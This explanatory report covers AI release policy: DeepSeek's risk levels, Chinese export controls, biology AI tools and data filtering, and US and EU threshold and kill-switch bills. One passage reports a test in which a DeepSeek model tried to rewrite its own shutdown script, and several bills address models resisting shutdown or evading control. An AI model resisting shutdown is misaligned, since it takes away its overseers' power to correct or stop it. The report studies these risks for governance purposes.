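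Tencent made a similar choice when it reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' hacking ability, and soon their ability in biology, would become great enough to do real harm. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, considers data removal a good balance of cost and effectiveness but says no existing method eliminates the risk.

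Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.AI carried out security reviews and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems. This leaves the model just as useful to defenders and researchers, but protects only the organisations that Z.AI warned, and only if they had time to fix the weaknesses.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, published a 12-page summary of its policy on the most serious risks. The company still favours open weights but no longer publishes them automatically. It will approve hosted access and publication of the weights separately, so a model may be approved for only one.

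DeepSeek rates each model in four areas: hacking, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. To set the level, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest one that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

| Level | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
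|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A comparison with DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Proof of a safety margin below the red lines, and the ethics committee's approval |

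A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. No level rules out open weights completely, but at L3 the presumption is against releasing them unless DeepSeek documents a sufficient margin. At L2 it must also consider releasing the model in phases. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

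The ethics committee has at least seven members. They come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), and the committee can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them. DeepSeek also separates the people who test models from those who manage releases. This is useful, but everyone involved still works for a company that wants to release its models. DeepSeek sets no numerical limits. It doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the margin for an L3 model, but each new release will come with a public statement that lists the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing.

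刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek has already changed its position once, though towards caution. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would open even its strongest models, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026), which relied on Russian retellings of the meeting.

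#### Levels that move with the competition

DeepSeek measures its models against other developers' models, so a model's level can change without any change to the model itself. For example, if the best open model scores 50 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80, a DeepSeek candidate that scores 60 is L2. If a competitor then publishes an open model that scores 65, the candidate drops to L1 and DeepSeek can publish it without asking the committee.

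This makes sense as a measure of marginal risk. It also makes holding back an L3 model easier for a developer, who can expect to publish it later, once stronger models exist and the old one has dropped a level or two. But the least careful developer sets the standard for the others. In September, a DeepSeek model slightly weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3 would have been L1, even though GLM-5.3 nearly matched a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. DeepSeek could correct this by also checking L1 models against its red lines, at least where the strongest open model has never passed such a check.

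#### Testing without guardrails

Before opening a model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that run on its servers. In a recent loss-of-control evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Tse and colleagues, who include Concordia AI staff, had left loss of control out of their November framework because they saw no substantial evidence that opening the weights makes it worse. The threefold difference is a reason to reconsider that decision, although one test of one model can't show how often such behavior would occur in real use.

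Removing the filters is a weaker test than malicious fine-tuning. It covers misuse by someone who runs the downloaded model unchanged, but not by someone who trains it further for an attack. This may be good enough for an L1 model, since an attacker would do better to start with a stronger one. At L2 or L3, the model being tested may be the strongest starting point available, so DeepSeek would learn more from malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

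### Alibaba keeps its best weights

Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, took the simplest precaution and released the latest version of its flagship model without the weights. Ding and Anderson count this among the Chinese developers' moves to limit hacking. Safety may not have been the only reason, because a closed flagship also brings paying customers to Alibaba's large cloud business. Alibaba still opened a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode reported on the same day it published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

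Keeping the weights private is harder for developers with fewer computers. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American chip controls make it difficult for Chinese startups to serve all their users while training the next model. When they publish the weights, other companies run the models on their own computers. A rule that allowed only hosted access would therefore be harder on a Chinese startup than on OpenAI or Alibaba.

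### China's draft export controls

Chinese developers also have to consider what their government will allow. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies and invited public comment. The Indian Express reports that the ministry would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. Ding and Anderson add that language models that officials deem "world-leading" could face limits on deployment abroad. Like DeepSeek's L3, this standard is relative, so a model that meets it now may no longer do so in a few months.

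The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

The exemption makes practical sense because requiring a licence for weights that are already public, such as K3's, would burden honest companies without protecting anyone. But it may also reward a developer for publishing early. If the test is whether a technology was public on the day the final list takes effect, a developer with a nearly finished model can avoid the licence by publishing the day before.

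In the invented example above, a second month of testing avoided $25 million of expected harm and delayed release at a cost of $20 million. If waiting meant missing the deadline, and a licence cost another $10 million in paperwork and lost time, the delay would cost $30 million. The developer would then publish after one month, leaving everyone else to bear the extra risk.

Several things reduce this incentive. Simplified licensing may turn out to be quick and cheap. The interim duty to register exports may let officials learn of a release in advance. A developer that rushed out a dangerous model to beat a deadline would also risk repercussions.

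Events since October don't suggest a rush either. Tencent cut back its model's hacking functions, and DeepSeek made its rules stricter. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro within three weeks of the draft, but it had weakened the model first. It is hard to know how much of this caution the draft caused, because Moonshot must have started filtering its training data well before 16 October.

The ministry could remove the incentive to hurry by exempting only models that were already public on the day it announced the draft. It could also make the licence easier to get for developers that had done a worst-case test, so that the extra month of testing would save them time later.

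Beijing probably doesn't want to discourage open models much. Webster argues that these models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, helped startups attract investors and staff, and undercut American companies' prices. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster takes this to mean that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. The draft fits that view, since it contains both a ban on malware tools and an exemption for published models.

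### Between closed and open

DeepSeek's phased release and Moonshot's two weeks of hosted access before releasing K3's weights both fall between closed and open release. Researchers have long described release as a gradient between the two. Two recent proposals would formalize this gradient, but they differ on whether the strongest models should ever be open.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes letting developers openly release an advanced model once there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Developers would bear the burden of proof, and outside evaluators would help set the standard. The paper objects that one company can currently publish, with hardly any testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous.

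Toh and Jain propose that an independent body sort models into three tiers. Models for learning could be fully open. Models for research and development could be open, downloadable by registered users, or hosted, with more controls as their abilities increase. Frontier models would never be available for public download. Toh and Jain say their scheme decides who may use a model, whereas earlier proposals addressed how a developer should release one. In practice, it would still determine which weights a developer could publish.

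A model's tier also depends on more than its ability. A model that can act for long periods without supervision moves towards the top tier even if its test scores are moderate, and so does one built for a sensitive field such as power grid control. A developer can't get a lower tier by declaring that a powerful model is for education.

The two proposals would probably treat gpt-oss alike, since OpenAI had evidence that even a maliciously trained version was not very dangerous. They differ on a frontier model whose developer has equally thorough evidence. Özcan and colleagues could accept its release, but Toh and Jain could not, because they think tests of the original model reveal little about the versions other people will make from it. Malicious fine-tuning partly addresses this problem, since the developer makes and tests a dangerous version in advance. But it worked for gpt-oss largely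 because the model was weak enough to leave a wide safety margin. A frontier model's margin is narrow, and one training trick that the testers didn't think of could eliminate it. For now, Toh and Jain's rule is safer for the few most capable models, provided that a model can move down a tier as it ages.

The middle category in Toh and Jain's scheme is less secure. It would allow some research models to be released with open weights under licences that restrict their use. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such licences work, and cite reports that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

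Limiting downloads to registered users has a related weakness, since a single recipient can leak the file. If 1,000 organisations hold the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 50 organisations it is about 5%. A developer could therefore give the weights to government testers and a few dozen security firms some weeks before the planned release, and would probably still be able to change its mind.

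## Biology models: rating specialised tools by misuse risk

Frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon, and so could the narrower AI tools that biologists use. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe these tools as highly capable AI trained on biological data. One tool may estimate how a mutation changes a protein, while another proposes a new gene sequence. University groups build many of these tools and give them away, so often no company safety team oversees them and shutting down a server wouldn't stop people using them.

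### Why rules for chatbots fit poorly

Biology tools are often dual-use. A model that predicts how a virus may mutate helps vaccine designers prepare for the next variant, but it could also help someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. A chatbot can refuse a request that sounds malicious, but a user of a protein model typically enters a sequence and gets back a score or another sequence, without stating a purpose. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) notes that existing safety frameworks rely on refusals and content filters because they were designed for language models.

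Many of the tools are also small. A model with three billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a six-gigabyte file that runs on a good gaming computer. Scarce chips give governments some control over the largest open-weight models, but models this small don't need them. Legal thresholds based on computing power may not cover such models either.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some tools could make deadlier attacks possible without making attacks any easier for beginners. That risk is closer to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold than to CB-1. Use of these tools may not stay limited to specialists, because general-purpose AI agents can increasingly choose and run them for a user, as Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes. A tool's rating can therefore become outdated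 when someone else releases a better agent.

### The Global Risk Index

In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. According to Zakaria, the researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, mostly by searching the scientific literature. They shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier and picked 57 of those to assess. The 57 tools cover eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments.

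Researchers scored each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant abilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores and sorted the tools into three bands. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports how many tools fell into the top two.

| Band | Tools | Share | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Case-by-case follow-up |
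| Lowest | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Eight of the 13 Red tools, or 61.5%, were fully open source, though this share is partly a result of the index counting availability towards the score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and how accessible it was. If developers had been holding back their riskiest tools, the more dangerous ones should have been harder to get. A sample of 57 tools could miss a weak relationship, but there is little sign that developers held tools back. Bengio and colleagues cite a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

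The combined score helps a government decide which existing tools to examine first. It is less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish, because the score depends on availability, which publishing would change. For example, a dangerous tool that only ten laboratories can use might be rated Amber, then Red once its weights are published online. Before release, an assessor needs either the ability score alone or a separate combined score for each release option.

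*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the researchers also kept the names of the 57 tools out of the index. A public list of the most dangerous free tools would help attackers. But without the names, a university or download site can't tell from the index which files deserve attention, so the rating can't trigger a restriction by itself.

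RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously. This should help keep the index current, since most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the original research. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get the detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that estimates risk from a tool's characteristics and the developer's release plans. Developers could use it early enough to change a release. The result would still be a self-assessment, and RAND says it will not serve as a safety certificate.

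### GPT-Rosalind and trusted access

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 and offers it only through trusted access. It is a frontier reasoning model specialised for the life sciences, much broader than the tools in the index, and can operate many such tools for its user. In a test by Dyno Therapeutics, which also tested Claude Mythos 5, GPT-Rosalind's best submissions beat about 95% of human experts at predicting the behaviour of RNA sequences and about 84% at designing them. OpenAI counted the best of ten submissions while Anthropic averaged eight attempts, so the two companies' results aren't comparable.

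According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company checks that applicants do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure environment. At first only business customers in the United States could apply, but on 11 September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

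OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers in which approval now comes. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. The Research tier is for frontier biology and requires a further review. Only a limited set of organisations in the Research tier can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Below both tiers, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites vetted organisations to use its general models for biology. Access therefore depends on both a rating of the model and a judgement of the organisation.

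Such checks can keep out an anonymous stranger but are weaker against a trusted employee with bad intentions. They also cover only OpenAI's model. OpenAI gives all users of its coding product, Codex, a plug-in that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 public databases and biology tools. This is reasonable, because those resources were already available, but it means that OpenAI restricts access to expert reasoning about biology and not to the tools.

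A few specialised tools have similar access limits. Bengio and colleagues mention AlphaProteo, a protein-design system that Google DeepMind offers only to selected researchers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed a general framework that applies stricter checks of users' legitimacy to riskier tools.

A university group would find vetting users harder than OpenAI does. If it had 2,000 users and spent an hour vetting each, the work would take one person more than a year full-time. The tool would earn nothing, and the group would also have to pay for servers. Funders or a shared hosting service could take over the work for the few tools that need it. Without such help, a vetting requirement would probably lead some groups to stop sharing their tools.

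### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA from organisms across the living world. To make the weights safer to publish, its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers left many viral sequences out of that protein model's training data for the same reason.

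Evo 2's training data did include viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers later used it and other models to design new viruses that attack the bacterium *E. coli*. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The exclusion thus left at least one promising medical use intact, but it may hinder others. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that a model with little knowledge of human viruses may be less useful for designing vaccines, a drawback that would matter most in an epidemic.

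Black and colleagues also tested whether someone could restore the missing ability. They trained a mid-sized version of Evo 2 further on public data of the kind its developers had excluded, then gave it a prediction task about a virus that was not in its training data. The original model did no better than guessing, which scores 0.5 on their scale. The retrained model scored 0.59, and an existing tool built for the task scored 0.8. So the retraining restored some ability, but anyone who wanted to perform that task would have done better with the existing tool. The researchers did not test whether the retrained model could design viruses. They also had to shorten the sequences it could read, so a better-equipped team might have restored more ability.

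Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They found that what Evo 2 learned from some viruses carried over quickly to their close relatives but much less well to more distant groups. With longer retraining, its predictions about the effects of mutations came close to those of a model whose developers had not excluded the data.

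Neither study could show how good Evo 2 would have been without the exclusion. In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made that comparison for another family of models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, training matching versions with and without viral data. On one task, the filtered models' predictions about viral proteins improved with model size only about 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did, compared with 99% as much for all other proteins. Filtering therefore mainly weakened predictions about viral proteins, and it had more effect on larger models.

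Restoring the lost performance also cost less than $80 in rented computing, even for the largest models, though the cost rose with size. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, and most of the loss occurred in one family of viruses, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Their tests measure how well a model handles viral proteins, and nobody has a reliable way to convert such a score into the chance that someone could make a weapon.

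The same researchers estimate that undoing data filtering in a mid-sized language model would cost under $100, given a suitable dataset. The figure may not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because that model is far larger and Moonshot removed hacking data instead.

Lack of expertise is also becoming less of a barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a coding agent helped someone with no biology expertise reverse Evo 2's data exclusion. GovAI still considers the risk from Evo 2 low, because other public models already outperform it.

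Restoring a missing ability takes data that teaches the ability as well as computing, unlike removing trained refusals. For proteins, most of that data is public, and without access to it the $80 of computing would be of little use.

### Grading the data itself

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose classifying data before anyone trains a model on it. They define five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from the data. Here are the levels in simplified form, with their suggested access rules.

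| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | Worrying traits of viruses that infect humans | Approval of each use |
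| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening before access |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their own programs and can take out only results that have been checked. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would also stay in the system. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to companies as well as scientists with public grants.

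This resembles the control of precursor chemicals in drug law, except that data can be copied as easily as weights. The proposal therefore covers only new data. It would not have prevented either group from retraining Evo 2, because they used sequences that were already public. It mainly targets the results of future experiments that measure the effects of changes to a virus. Such experiments require laboratories, money and skill, so fewer people can produce the data than can rent a computer.

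Bloomfield and colleagues expect experimental measurements to matter most for dangerous abilities, but they acknowledge that this is an assumption. Some models can already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses thrive. If larger models can infer the rest from public sequences, restricting new measurements will achieve less.

The retraining studies give the proposal some support. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests, leaving out some families of viruses had little effect on what a model learned about others, which suggests that models don't easily learn about the missing families from unrelated data. But Wei and colleagues found that models readily apply what they learn about one virus to its close relatives. A list of individual viruses would therefore protect much less than rules for whole groups. Lists of individual drugs had a similar weakness, because chemists responded by selling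 close variants.

Grading data by risk could also make open models easier to justify. If attackers can't get the data needed to restore an ability that a developer left out, the developer can publish the model's weights with more confidence. Researchers who never work with dangerous viruses would then keep their free tools, and only the few who do would face the checks.

### What the checks cost researchers

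Evidence on the burden of access checks comes mostly from older systems. The US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, has committees that decide who may use human genetic data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the committees can take months to consider a request, and scientists complain that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of research. Appealing is difficult or impossible. Citing these problems, the researchers propose a guaranteed deadline for each decision and an appeal to an independent body.

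OpenAI's programme has some of the same faults. To get GPT-Rosalind, an authorised member of an organisation has to verify the organisation and describe its research. After OpenAI's review, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and the price, and someone then assigns permissions to each user. The help page gives no date by which OpenAI will decide and mentions no appeal outside the company. OpenAI has a separate plan for academic laboratories, but it covers only US universities and does not let the laboratories connect the model to their own software. A small university laboratory in Kenya would need a business agreement instead. These rules favour large drug companies, which have lawyers and compliance staff, over the academic groups that make many of the field's tools.

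Secure research environments have a better record. Health researchers in England and the United States already use them to study patient data, and Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that they work at scale without ruining the analysis. Nobody has shown that they work for training large AI models, which requires many expensive chips inside the secure system. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

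Delay is most harmful during an outbreak, when laboratories around the world need the same data at once. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The exemption gives up some security, since whatever scientists publish during the outbreak stays public afterwards, but hindering a possible attacker does not justify slowing the response to an actual epidemic.

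The benefits of the checks are harder to measure. No study mentioned here shows that a check has stopped an attack, and attacks are too rare for such evidence to accumulate. The studies do show that some controls are easy to get around. This favours strict checks on a very small number of tools and datasets over mild checks on many. If 1,000 laboratories each spend two days on an application, they lose 2,000 working days of research. A rule that affects only 30 of them takes 60 days and leaves reviewers time to examine each case properly. Such a narrow rule seems feasible for tools, since about half of even the most advanced ones in the index needed no immediate action.

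### Which step each control affects

Harvard's Belfer Center says the risk comes from combining AI models, biological data and manufacturing, which together can turn a digital design into a physical product. An attacker would need all three, and each control affects a different step.

| Control | Step it affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grading data | Getting the data to train or retrain a model | Much of the data is already public |
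| Leaving data out of training | Using a published model for design | Retraining is cheap |
| Trusted access | Planning, design and troubleshooting with a hosted model | Downloadable tools may do the same |
| Screening of DNA orders | Turning a design into material | Some dangerous designs may look harmless |
| Laboratory rules | Handling and growing the material | Attackers may ignore them |

Existing law acts mostly at the last two steps. In a paper written at a hackathon in April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues looked at 18 American and British laws, policies and guidelines relevant to protein design. They found none that imposes an enforceable duty when an AI tool produces a design, before anyone orders or makes the material.

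They regard this as a gap, but there is good reason to put much of the effort into the later steps. A company that screens DNA orders can catch a dangerous design from any tool, including one that no assessor has rated. Screening also puts little burden on vaccine researchers if companies can quickly recognise legitimate customers.

However, the same tools can defeat screening. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed sequences could get past screening software while keeping a harmful structure, which prompted work on better detection. Restricting the few most capable design tools would give screeners time to improve their software, and assessors could help by rating each new tool on whether current screening recognises its designs. If screening misses them, the developer could delay publishing the weights until the software can detect them, even if the tool's other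 abilities are unremarkable.

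## Laws and bills that classify by computing power, capability or developer

Legislators who want to regulate dangerous AI models must first define which models they mean. So far they have mostly used the amount of computing power used in training, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Some bills would instead classify models by what they can do, and some proposals by the size of the developer. The same model can be covered under one of these tests and exempt under another.

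### Lines at 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The European Union's AI Act has a class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), a model belongs in this class if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Officials presume this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 such models from 12 developers by June 2025. Under the Act, a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

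Legislators in California and New York set their computing-power threshold ten times higher and applied the main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
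| Before or at release | Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line; test the model and reduce its risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
| After release | Report serious incidents | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report safety incidents |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
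| Power to stop a release | No advance approval, but the Commission can seek to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None |

The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). The amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 relies on disclosure instead. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, as Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie notes.

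A US Senate bill introduced in 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would use the 10^26 line differently, only to choose which models the government tests. That is probably the best use of computing power as a measure. The Department of Energy would run the tests, some of them secret, and look for dangers such as weaponisation and loss of control, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to disclose information about their systems beforehand, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

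### What a count of operations misses

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Californian legislators used the same figure in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill's supporters wanted a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that nobody has shown that models become dangerous at this threshold. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

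OpenAI trained the o1 models to reason before answering, and such models do better when they have more time to reason. A count of training operations leaves out that extra computing, as well as the effect of running hundreds of small models together on one task.

Which operations count toward the threshold is open to dispute. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations training a model and another 5 × 10^25 having an older model write the training text. The model is over the threshold if writing the text counts, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, and well under it otherwise. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and about models that keep learning after release. They expect developers to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold, and regulators to respond with intrusive audits.

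A fixed line also gets cheaper to cross. If a chip performs r useful operations a second and rents for p dollars an hour, C operations cost

C × p / (3,600 × r).

If, for illustration, a chip performs 500 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $167 million and 10^25 cost about $17 million. If the price of computing halves twice, a model at the higher threshold costs about $42 million, and many more companies can afford to train one.

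These faults matter less when the duties are light. If a harmless model exceeds California's threshold, its developer has to publish some documents. A ban on release would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

### Capability thresholds in Congress

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, is the clearest current example of a capability test. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The bill would also cover anyone who fine-tunes a harmless model until it meets a threshold.

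A covered developer would have seven days to report certain discoveries to the Secretary, including abilities that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons, theft of the weights, attempts by a model to evade human control, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day. A developer that found a dangerous hacking ability in its own tests would have to report it even before release, but the bill does not expressly allow the Secretary to stop the release. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June and has not advanced since, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

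Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far stricter bill in September. It would permanently ban "superintelligence", which they define partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Current models exceed people at some tasks and fall short at others, so someone would have to decide which tasks count.

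Measurement is the main difficulty with all such thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes another federal proposal because there are no agreed methods for evaluating even hacking and weapons abilities. The proposed remedy was for CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it would evaluate. The paper also notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

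Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Moran's bill would partly address this by barring officials from using a report to regulate or punish the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty or deal with the danger. But reporting still invites attention, and a developer that never tests its models for hacking ability has nothing to report. A capability threshold therefore needs a second rule that requires certain developers to run the tests.

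### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A separate draft statute by Ball uses a threshold of 25 million monthly American users.

Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast drugs with banking. A drugmaker can do little to make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each product. A safe financial product can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. The safety of a hosted model depends every day on its developer's monitoring and security, and some dangers don't come from any single model. A dishonest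 employee might sabotage safety systems, or a foreign state might steal a training method. A company might also have one model that is good at acting independently and another that can provide information about dangerous viruses, and the combination could be more dangerous than either model alone.

Spending is also easier for legislators to follow than training techniques, and a high threshold spares start-ups. The comparison with banks works less well for open weights. Once the weights are published, the developer's monitoring no longer affects how people use the copies, so officials need to assess the model itself.

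A developer's size can be as poor a proxy for risk as computing power. University groups publish many of the biology tools with the greatest potential for misuse, and none of these groups spends $1 billion a year on AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose their approach only for the most sophisticated general systems, and accept that it may include rules about particular models.

### Three proposals for an emergency stop

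The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with four other members, would set requirements based on both computing power and developer size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report before or at release. A developer would also need a published safety framework and yearly audits if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its models' benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks, much as regulators weigh benefits against harms when they decide whether to approve a medicine.

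The first size test requires both revenue and spending, so a start-up that spent $5 billion before selling anything would be exempt from the framework and the audits. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't extend it to small models if those became more dangerous.

Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers hosted systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market prices, and whose operators earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. At the illustrative rent above, $100 million buys 6 × 10^25 operations. That number rises as computing gets cheaper, which keeps ordinary models out but also excludes dangerous models that are more efficient.

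Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which it shared privately with congressional offices and which became public in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the underlying framework, which would cover developers of very large models if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and submit to outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department.

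All three texts include a way to stop a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Grounds | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident has occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing ten deaths | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
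| Possible before release? | Yes | No, unless the incident happens in internal use | Yes |
| When a court can review the case | Usually after a final order | As soon as the order exists | Before the halt |

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model.

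It is unclear whether the $1 billion limit refers to expected harm or to the size of the possible harm. The earlier example of a jailbreak with a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage has an expected harm of $50 million, a twentieth of what the government needs. If the limit refers to possible harm, the jailbreak qualifies, provided that a judge accepts a 1% chance as "foreseeable" and "imminent". The FRONTIER Act, which requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, leaves the same doubt. Setting a minimum probability would resolve it, though nobody could estimate the probability precisely.

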